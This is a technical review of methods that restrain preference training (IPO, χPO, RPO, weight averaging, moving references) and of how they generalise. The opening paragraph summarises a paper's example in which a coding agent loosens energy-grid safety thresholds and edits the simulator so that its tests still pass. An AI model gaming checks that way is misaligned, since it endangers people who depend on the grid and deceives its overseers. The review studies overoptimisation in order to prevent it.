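A chatbot's reward usually depends on the text of one response. An agent that acts in the world may instead be rewarded for outcomes, which leaves it free to choose how to achieve them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study such an agent when it knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

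They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy that knows nothing about the environment or about what people want will mostly achieve nothing, which is harmless. An agent that knows the environment but maximises an unrelated objective will rearrange the world in ways that are almost certainly bad. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

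bits needed ≥ D / q

Here q measures attainability. Each possible outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and q is the highest of these chances. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One coin's chance of heads is the threshold, and the other's is roughly the value of pursuing an unrelated objective. The proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one turns out to be possible.

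Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an unrelated objective is worth 0.01, and q is one in a billion. D is then 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. InstructGPT's reward data contained at most about 1.2 million comparisons, each of which supplies at most one bit. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, and the number of bits required is proportional to 1/q. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays very large. But comparisons need not supply all the information, since a reward model built on a language model already contains a great deal about what people value.

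The same paper also has a result that favours restraint, called Goldilocks' law. The agent now maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. With the right proxy and penalty strength, the agent can do better than those policies however little information the developer can supply, provided that some of those policies are better than others in the true environment. The penalty must be strong enough to prevent catastrophe but weak enough for the agent to be useful.

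The theorem supports underfitting in principle but doesn't specify how strong the penalty β should be. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the developer's proxy is suitable. It also starts from an uninformed policy, which is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious damage, whereas a pretrained language model already knows a lot about software, people and the world. Staying close to the pretrained model limits how much the flawed objective can change its behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show that its original behaviour is safe.

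## Which methods underfit on purpose, and what does each one change?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model during the final stage of preference training. Developers can also soften the labels or regularize the reward model before that stage, or average the trained weights with the original ones afterwards. Each method corrects some errors but not others.

### Finite targets for each pair

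Let g be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. DPO's loss on the pair is −log σ(βg), and the slope of this loss is

−β × σ(−βg)

The slope is negative for every g, so if all the labels on a pair agree, widening the gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap minimises it. Raising β brings the loss close to zero at a smaller g, but the loss still has no minimum. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the problem to the lack of a reward model, which provided some regularisation in the older method.

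In 2023 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss instead:

loss = (g − 1/(2β))²

This loss is lowest when the gap g equals 1/(2β), and it rises again if the gap widens further. With a β of 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss stops falling once training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by e⁵, or about 150.

If annotators disagree, the best gap under IPO is smaller. When a share p prefers A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2β). For the ten annotators, seven of whom chose A, that is 0.2/β, compared with 0.85/β under DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the methods differ because DPO in effect maximises the log odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit, while IPO maximises the probability of winning, which can't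 exceed 1. The survey also describes a synthetic experiment with a few fixed options in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

Label smoothing keeps DPO's loss but treats each label as possibly wrong. At 10% smoothing the loss is

−0.9 × log σ(βg) − 0.1 × log σ(−βg)

and the minimum lies where σ(βg) = 0.9, which makes βg equal to log 9, or about 2.2. This is finite but much looser than IPO, whose target in the same units is 0.5, equivalent to a 62% preference. With a β of 0.1, smoothing lets training multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion. To match IPO's target, a developer would have to treat 38% of the labels as wrong.

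IPO also has drawbacks. It sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes harder on pairs whose true gap is small and more gently on pairs whose true gap is large, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can fit a pair perfectly under IPO and still rank it wrongly. If the reference policy gives the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the preferred one, and β is 0.1, the fully trained policy still favours the rejected response by almost 7 to 1.

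Underfitting on purpose can also lower the quality of a model's answers. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) compared several methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after tuning each method's settings. IPO, which underfits on purpose, scored below DPO on all four models in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers and the scores are corrected for length. On the base version of Llama 3, for example, IPO scored 14.4% and DPO 18.2%.

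### Responses that nobody rated

A finite gap doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the data contain a single comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. DPO splits the probability evenly between *a* and *c* and gives *b* none, although *c* is the worst response and nobody rated it.

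As Rafailov and colleagues pointed out, DPO's loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two rated responses. IPO's loss does the same. With a β of 0.1, a policy that assigns 50% to a, 0.3% to b and 49.7% to c meets IPO's target, within rounding. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO limits how far this ratio moves, but not how far either probability moves.

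Regularised preference optimisation (RPO), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds an imitation term with a weight w:

loss = DPO loss − w × log π(preferred response)

In the example, the imitation term moves all the probability to a. Raising β wouldn't reliably do the same. Liu and colleagues show that, for a given pair, β changes only the size of DPO's update, while the imitation term also changes its direction. The term pulls the policy towards the preferred answers in the dataset, so it protects the policy only if those answers are good.

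When used to retrain two 7-billion-parameter chat models, RPO scored 23.3% on AlpacaEval 2 against 21.2% for DPO on one model, and 15.5% against 15.4% on the other. DPO also made the preferred responses in the data much less probable during training, and RPO reduced this decline. However, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this approach, DPO with an imitation term, can still overoptimise unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true of language models.

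### Restraining the reward model

Training a reward model for a single epoch is the simplest restraint, but it limits all the scores at once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) instead updates the labels after each epoch, moving each one part of the way towards the probability that the current model predicts. Suppose two pairs both start with a label of 1, and after one epoch the model predicts 90% for the first, whose responses are common in the data, and 55% for the second, whose responses are rare. Moving halfway changes the labels to 0.95 and 0.775, so the model is now trained towards a much smaller score gap for the rare pair.

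This discounts scores most where they rest on the least evidence, which is the kind of shrinkage needed to counter the optimizer's curse. It relies on the model learning well-covered pairs first. If a rare pair resembles many common ones, the model will learn it quickly too, and the method will treat one person's accidental choice as well supported.

A reward model also inherits knowledge from the language model it starts as, and training on comparisons can damage this knowledge. Yang, Ding and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-producing layer next to the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, the network's internal representation of the text, and training minimises

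(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The text loss can take several forms. The most reliable one rewards the model for giving a high probability to the preferred response. This pulls the hidden states towards ones that are still useful for writing text. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons from the training distribution that a 2-billion-parameter reward model ranked correctly:

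| Reward model | 40,000 comparisons | 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original network frozen, only the scoring layer trained | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Text loss added | 71.5% | 73.2% |

Freezing the network limits fitting the most, and training it on ten times as much data did not improve it. The text loss helped more when data were scarce, as expected of shrinkage, and helped even more on unfamiliar data. Label smoothing gave no benefit here, but accuracy is a poor test of it because smoothing could improve a model's probabilities without changing its rankings.

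### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report what looks like direct evidence for underfitting the reward model. They saved reward models at many points in training, used each one to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, and scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. On every measure, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

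Two problems weaken this result. The scores came from other reward models, which were hardly more accurate than the best one tested (69.6% against about 69% for relevance). There were also many moderately accurate reward models and only one that was the most accurate, so if the results are noisy, one of the moderate models is more likely to come out on top by chance (the optimizer's curse).

Part of the paradox may have nothing to do with overfitting. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The time that training needs to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

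(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance here is the spread of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can give scores with almost no spread.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the gold reward. One of the several was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with a proxy reward model that had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one epoch, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. For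 the first couple of epochs, some proxies raised the gold reward more than training directly on the unsqueezed gold reward did. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

Chen and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. For relevance and completeness, their best reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones did, but for factuality they gave less varied scores.

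Halving every score from a reward model divides the variance by four, which by the theorem raises the minimum training time by about 59%. It also has the same effect on the final policy as doubling β, so the policy has less far to move and moves more slowly. But developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread before training the policy, as Razin and colleagues did, and this cancels both the shrinkage and the slowdown. Rescaling preserves only changes in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, such as those made by iterative data smoothing.

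### A stronger penalty on rare responses

At the policy stage, the usual restraint is the KL coefficient, but Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case showed that it can do little to limit rare responses. If a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1% and reduces all the others proportionally, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

Huang and colleagues replace most of the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which for a single prompt is

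½ × sum over responses of (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

Dividing by π₀(y) heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds a penalty of 50, compared with 0.08 under the other measure. The two measures nearly agree for common responses, and raising a probability from 10% to 11% adds about 0.0005 under either.

The χ² divergence is a good measure of doubt about a reward model's scores because it limits how much larger their error can be on a new policy's responses. Let C be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's responses, which equals one plus twice the χ² divergence. If the root-mean-square error of the scores is e on the reference policy's responses, their average error on the new policy's responses is at most e × √C. In the example, C is about 101, so the average error could be ten times as large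 as e even though the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. The χ² penalty is therefore largest where the scores may be least reliable, provided the labelled responses came from the reference policy.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one term in DPO's loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/π₀(y), χPO uses

z + log z

and it also caps the resulting score gap. Suppose a response with a reference probability of one in a million scores 1 point above all the others, and β is 0.1. Ordinary KL regularisation raises it to about 2%, while χPO raises it to about nine in a million. This is excellent protection if the score is a mistake, and a serious loss if the response is a rare but much better answer.

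The limit restricts long answers more than short ones. Making each of 200 tokens 5% more probable makes the whole answer about 17,000 times more probable. The KL-regularised optimum in this example could allow an increase that large, but a ninefold limit allows only about 1% per token.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, while methods like DPO may need data that cover every policy they could produce. In one constructed case with n comparisons, the reward lost by DPO shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, whatever β is. With a well-chosen β, the reward lost by χPO shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 therefore halves the lost reward for DPO and divides it by ten for χPO.

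They also trained both methods to summarise Reddit posts:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO both get their best results at the most cautious setting, a β of 0.05 and one epoch, where they are tied within the margin of error. χPO therefore mainly protects against a badly chosen β or too much training, and a developer who can find the right settings for DPO gains little from it on this task. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce these results.

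### Weighting pairs by what the policy now writes

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's loss acts like a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference. This effect weakens as training moves the policy further away. DPO still evaluates the policy on old responses that it may no longer produce, and probability can shift to responses outside the dataset.

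Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by

π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) × π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)

with an upper limit so that a few pairs can't dominate. This is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. If training has made both responses a hundred times less probable, the pair's weight falls to one in ten thousand and it has almost no further influence. Since DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, more and more pairs drop out, and training in effect stops by itself. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy is, and this method doesn't, but it also can't tell a harmful change from a useful one.

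Nguyen and colleagues tested importance weighting on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On a summarisation task with a β of 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse, while importance weighting maintained its performance at a lower KL divergence. With a β of 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the others did and still had the highest win rate, so its advantage doesn't come only from staying closer to the reference. On a public dialogue dataset, GPT-4 chose its answers over the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO, 67.2% for χPO and 66.5% for RPO. The ranking was different on AlpacaEval 2, where χPO came first with 6.9%, ahead of importance weighting at 6.3%.

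### Training without a reference policy

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference policy. Another form of caution might replace that policy if caution were all it provided. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token, multiplied by β, and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, SimPO scored 22.0% on the base version of Llama 3, above DPO's 18.2%.

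Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, apart from its margin and length correction, is the counterpart of an objective that rewards entropy instead of penalising KL divergence. When they optimised that objective with reinforcement learning, training the policy on its own new responses instead of a fixed dataset, it mostly failed. At a learning rate where KL-regularised training was stable, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimised quickly, however large the entropy bonus was. At much lower learning rates the smallest model improved, but it did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not end up better than it was before preference training in any run.

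As a policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus instead grows as the policy's responses become less probable, so it can reward further drift. SimPO probably avoids this because its fixed dataset and margin limit what it can learn. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, on a single task, so chance may explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable. That model's collapse is less likely to be chance, since it failed at all six strengths of the bonus.

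### Averaging the weights

Developers can also train a policy without much restraint and pull it back afterwards. If θ₀ stands for the network's weights before preference training and θ₁ for the weights after it, the averaged model uses

θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

with λ between 0 and 1. When the changes are small enough for the network's outputs to respond in a straight line, the averaged policy is proportional to

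π₀(y) × (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^λ

If the trained policy π₁ is the KL-regularised optimum for some β, the interpolated policy is the optimum for β/λ. Going halfway back to the reference policy (λ = 0.5) is then the same as having trained with twice the β. In the earlier example with a vague, a good and a flattering response, a λ of 0.25 would turn the policy for a β of 0.25 into the one for a β of 1, raising the gold reward from 0.052 to 0.379. Real networks follow this rule only roughly. A developer can try many values of λ after a single training run, instead of training again for each β.

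*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Yong Lin and colleagues, compared a wide range of methods for reducing the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier skills during preference training. Simply averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between preference reward and retained skills. WARP, a 2024 method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, combines several separately trained policies and then moves the result part of the way back towards the initial weights.

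Averaging four independent runs cuts the variance between runs to a quarter and keeps everything the runs have in common. Moving the weights halfway back to their initial values also cuts that variance to a quarter, but it halves what the model has learned. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages models trained on different rewards, suggests that lower variance may explain why such averages sometimes beat a single model trained on the combined reward. But if all the runs use the same labels, they share the same label noise, and only moving back towards the initial weights reduces it.

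### A reference that moves

Some methods improve results by weakening the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) updates the reference policy during training, either by mixing in a little of the current policy's weights at every step or by replacing the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. Each replacement lets the policy move further. Under IPO, for example, it adds another 1/(2β) to the gap that training aims for on each pair.

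Updating the reference model during training raised scores, even though by the logic of underfitting it should have done harm. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 18.2% to 27.7% with DPO and from 14.4% to 29.5% with IPO. The models trained this way also gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the original model. Gorbatovski and colleagues think that ordinary DPO can get stuck in a phase where the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fall, and that resetting the reference helps it escape.

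This is the strongest evidence here against treating distance from the starting model as harmful in itself. Still, replacing the reference too often let the model move too freely and made results worse. In summarisation with a smaller model, replacing the reference every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 42%, but replacing it every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalizes divergence from a mixture of the initial and current policies. On all three datasets tested, and across a range of penalty strengths (β), this method achieved more reward for a given amount of divergence than methods with a fixed reference. However, the paper measured the method's divergence from the mixture, which moves with the policy, so the comparison is biased in the method's favor.

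### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The methods so far mostly apply one rule to every pair. Deng and colleagues argue that DPO limits its updates on the wrong pairs, underfitting the hard ones and overfitting the easy ones. DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−βg), where g is only the change since the reference policy in the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 in log odds and β is 0.1, then after training has closed 15 of the 20, the policy still favours the rejected response by about 150 to 1, but the pair's weight has dropped from 50% to 18%. A pair that the reference already ranked correctly by a wide margin also starts with a weight of 50%, though the policy has little left to learn from it.

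AMaPO, their alternative, builds on SimPO. Let r be the current score gap on a pair, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the gaps in the current batch. The method computes

d = m × (m − r)/s

If d is positive, the pair has to reach a margin of β × e^d; otherwise the margin is zero. Suppose m is 1 and s is 0.5. A misranked pair with a gap of −0.5 has a d of 3. With β set to 3, the paper's best value, its margin is about 60, so it gets almost full weight. A pair with a gap of 1.2 is above the mean, so its margin is zero and its weight is 23%.

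On the base version of Llama 3, AMaPO scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of SimPO's 22.0%. Deng and colleagues also used a benchmark where the preferred response in each hard pair has worse style than the rejected one. With a Mistral model, DPO ranked 89.8% of the easy pairs and 18.7% of the hard pairs correctly, while AMaPO ranked 86.4% and 25.4% correctly. Both models scored below the 50% expected by chance on the hard pairs, so they were still following style.

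The case for fitting easy pairs less closely is weaker. When Deng and colleagues removed the zero margin for pairs above the mean, the base model's AlpacaEval score fell from about 26% to 22%. The instruction-tuned model's AlpacaEval score rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, but its score on a second benchmark fell from 7.2 to 6.7 out of 10.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Chengqian Gao and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. They removed the pairs that were hardest for models to learn and ran ordinary DPO on the rest, which gave higher win rates than training on all the pairs. They argue that some examples are too difficult for a model of a given size to learn, and that trying to fit them harms the model.

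The disagreement is largely about why a pair is hard. A pair should get more weight if its label is right and the model hasn't yet learned the distinction, but no weight if the label is wrong. Suppose 18% of labels go against the majority, as typical agreement rates between annotators imply, and the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. When the model agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs, only a quarter of the pairs where it contradicts the label are mislabelled. That share rises to half when the model agrees with the majority on 82% of pairs, and to about four-fifths at 95%.

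Boosting the hard pairs makes sense early in training or when the labels are very clean, and dropping them makes sense once the model is more reliable than a single annotator. AMaPO's tests on instruction-tuned models favoured boosting because one reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. These labels avoid the inconsistency of human annotators, and the gap between best and worst is usually wide. Neither approach can correct a bias that the model and the annotators share, because the mislabelled pairs would then look easy.

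The table compares the methods. Unless it says otherwise, the percentages are win rates.

| Method | What it pulls back, and towards what | Formula or setting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | The gap on each pair, towards a fixed value | Gap in log odds of 1/(2β) | 14.4% against 18.2% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Label smoothing | The gap on each pair, towards a looser fixed value | Score gap of log 9 at 10% smoothing | Reward model accuracy of 71.5% against 72.1% without it |
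| RPO | Probability on unrated responses, towards the preferred answers in the data | DPO loss − w × log π(preferred) | 23.3% against 21.2% for DPO on one model, level on another |
| Iterative data smoothing | The labels, towards the model's own predictions | Labels move part of the way after each epoch | Shrinks rarely seen pairs most, by design |
| Text loss on hidden states | The reward model's features, towards ones that still produce text | (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss | Accuracy of 71.5% against 68.8% with 40,000 comparisons |
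| KL coefficient | The whole policy, towards the reference | β × KL divergence | Gold reward stops changing sooner as β rises |
| χPO | Mainly large increases in rare responses, towards the reference | z + log z in place of log z | Level with DPO at the best settings, 51.6% against 0.5% at the loosest |
| Importance weighting | Updates from pairs the policy no longer produces, towards zero | Loss × the product of both probability ratios, capped | 74.0% against 71.1% for DPO on dialogue |
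| Entropy bonus, no reference | The policy's certainty, towards an even spread | Reward − β × average log π per token | Overoptimised at learning rates where a KL penalty was stable |
| Weight averaging | All the changes to the network, towards the original weights | θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) | Best trade-off between reward and earlier skills in Lin's comparison |
| AMaPO | Effort on easy pairs, in favour of hard ones | Margin of β × e^d below the batch mean, zero above it | 26.4% against 22.0% for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
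| Dropping hard pairs | The influence of the hardest pairs, towards zero | Remove them, then run DPO | Higher win rates than DPO on all the data |

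## Do underfitted policies behave better in situations they were not trained on?

Most tests so far used new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. For example, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise other Reddit posts. Users also bring kinds of tasks that no annotator has judged, and the argument from variance gives much less guidance about those.

Suppose people want the model to move a distance d from the reference policy on some point, such as how blunt to be, and that the labels measure d with noise variance v. In another kind of situation, people want a move of t × d. If the developer keeps a fraction k of the measured move, the average squared error in the new situation is

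k²v + (kd − td)²

and the best fraction to keep is

k = t × d²/(d² + v)

For new prompts of the familiar kind, t is 1 and this is ordinary shrinkage. If d² equals v, the developer should keep half of the measured move. With d² and v still equal, the best fraction is a quarter in a situation where people want half as much extra bluntness, and three quarters where they want one and a half times as much. More labels reduce v but give no information about t, because they all come from the familiar kind of situation. Working out how a value should extend to a new setting, which some researchers call concept extrapolation, is a separate problem. Underfitting helps in a new situation if the learned preference applies less strongly there, and does harm if it applies more strongly.

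### Experiments that vary the strength of fit

Very few experiments vary how closely a model fits its preference data and then test it on a different kind of data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct one, though it tests reward models, not policies. It studies weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels the data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. A reward model with 1 or 2 billion parameters learned from a dataset's own labels and then labelled further pairs for a model with 8 billion. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one dataset and testing on the others in the same group.

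High accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset did not reliably indicate high accuracy on other datasets. After training on HelpSteer3, the larger Llama model correctly ranked 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same model reached 72.6% on the Anthropic data when trained on that dataset's own labels. The two datasets differ in many ways, including length: preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data.

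Le and colleagues then tried fitting the training data less closely, either by moving the trained weights partway back to their starting values or by stopping training early. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset, and the second is average accuracy on the two unfamiliar datasets. RAIL is one of the harmlessness datasets.

| Share of the weight change kept | Llama trained on HelpSteer3 | Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 | Llama trained on RAIL |
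|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.7%, 61.6% | 72.7%, 63.5% | 90.2%, 83.4% |
| 75% | 75.4%, 63.1% | 69.5%, 61.4% | 89.6%, 82.5% |
| 50% | 56.8%, 55.3% | 54.5%, 56.9% | 85.0%, 78.9% |
| 100%, stopped early | 76.5%, 63.5% | 71.9%, 61.6% | not tested |

Slight underfitting improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by 1.5 to 2 points in one setting and reduced it by 1 to 2 points in the others. Moving halfway back to the pretrained model reduced accuracy in every setting. This comparison probably understates how well underfitting would work for policies, because a pretrained language model can't score responses until it is trained to, whereas a policy moved halfway back to its reference still writes ordinary answers.

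Representation anchoring, a gentler restraint that Le and colleagues propose, did better. It penalises the distance between the network's hidden states and those of the original model. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets was 61.6% with no anchoring, 66.5% with the weakest anchoring they tried, and 64.2% with the strongest. For Qwen, the figures were 63.5%, 64.5% and 62.8%. Anchoring also raised Llama's accuracy on familiar data, from 75.7% to 77.6% on new HelpSteer3 pairs.

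But across all the datasets, ordinary weak-to-strong training fell 6.4 points short of a model trained on the test dataset's own labels, and anchoring reduced that shortfall only to 5.5 points. When the large model learned from the training dataset's original labels instead of the small model's, the shortfall was still 5.2 points. The small model's mistakes therefore accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, and the difference between datasets accounted for most of the rest.

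*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three values of β over three rounds of training. The middle value, 0.03, gave the best final scores on exam questions, school mathematics and open-ended chat, as we would expect if moderate restraint helps. However, the researchers changed the strength of an exploration bonus along with β, so the result can't be attributed to β alone.

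### Why a small gap can mislead

Karouzos and colleagues offer broader but less direct evidence. They varied the training method and the data but kept β at 0.1 for DPO. They trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters and OLMo models with 7 billion, using supervised training on example answers and five preference methods. Each experiment took human preferences from a source domain and tested transfer to a target domain. The pairs were Reddit posts and news articles for summaries, engineering and cooking questions for advice, and cybercrime and violence for safety.

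The table shows how often a GPT-5-nano judge preferred the Llama model's summaries to reference summaries when all the training data came from Reddit. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that train the policy on its own new responses, scored by a reward model.

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
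| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

The news results give limited support to Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that DPO over-specialises and that GRPO prevents this. All three preference methods scored within two points of one another on news, and GRPO's gap between Reddit and news is small mainly because GRPO did much worse than DPO on Reddit. DPO also raised the win rate on news by 22 points over supervised training, although it learned only from comparisons about Reddit posts.

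The OLMo results support the same conclusion. When the model learned from example news summaries before training on the Reddit comparisons, DPO had a gap of 30.6 points and GRPO had a gap of 15.9. DPO still won more often on news, at 60.4% compared with 52.1% for GRPO, so choosing the method with the smaller gap would have led to worse news summaries.

The gaps were small for advice, partly because the judge did not penalise models for failing to adapt. Models trained on engineering questions tended to answer cooking questions like engineers. When the researchers told the judge to penalise this, the DPO model's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

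One safety result does suggest that preference training can go too far. After supervised training on safe answers written by a larger model, OLMo responded safely to 95.6% of requests about violence. Adding DPO, with the larger model's answers as the preferred responses, reduced this to 63.1%. Two other preference methods kept the rate above 95%, so further preference training does not always cause such a drop.

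### What staying close to the reference cannot limit

A theoretical result helps to explain why restraint has mixed effects under a change of situation. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective that a developer measures and the one that matters. The measured objective uses a learned reward and a finite sample, while the other uses the true reward and the exact KL divergence. The bound adds three errors. One comes from sampling a limited number of prompts and responses. Another comes from capping the KL penalty on individual responses, which developers often do to keep training stable. The third comes from the reward model and has the same kind of limit as the one behind the χ² penalty: the reward model's root-mean-square error on familiar data, e, multiplied by a factor C for how far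 the data in actual use differ from those. Here C covers prompts as well as responses, and it is no larger than the product of two factors:

C ≤ C_prompt × C_policy

C_policy is 1 for a policy identical to the reference, if the reference supplied the labelled responses, and grows as the policy moves away. The χ² penalty limits this factor. C_prompt depends only on how the prompts in use differ from the labelled prompts, so no value of β can reduce it. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1% of the labelled prompts but half of those in use. C_prompt is then

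√(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99) ≈ 5

The bound on the reward model's error is five times as large as it would be on familiar prompts, even if training has not changed the policy. If the labelled prompts include no requests of this kind, the theorem does not apply. Collecting more prompts and responses for policy training reduces only the sampling error.

The product is also a reason to stay near the reference policy, since doing so limits the possible damage more when the prompts are unfamiliar. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an e of 0.05, reducing C_policy from 2 to 1 lowers the bound by 0.05 on familiar prompts and by 0.25 when C_prompt is 5.

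The bound describes the worst case, so the real error may be far smaller. Developers also can't calculate e from comparisons, because it measures distance from the true reward. Most importantly for underfitting, Tang and colleagues bound how wrong the measured objective can be, not how well the policy behaves, so a reference policy that behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation could still satisfy a tight bound.

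### Scores that dip and then recover

A developer who tests a model on unfamiliar tasks throughout training and stops as soon as the scores fall may stop much too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, which another model had written and software had checked for correct answers. After one epoch, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little in coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern and concluded that this kind of training doesn't generalise.

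Ren and colleagues continued for eight epochs. On several unfamiliar tasks, scores fell, recovered and finally passed those of the original model. To find out whether repetition itself helped, they also compared three schedules with 640 updates each:

| Test | Before training | 20,000 problems, one pass | 2,500 problems, eight passes | 20,000 problems, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37.5% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
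| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |

Eight passes over 2,500 problems gave better results on all three tests than one pass over eight times as many problems. The last schedule used larger batches, so it also processed more text.

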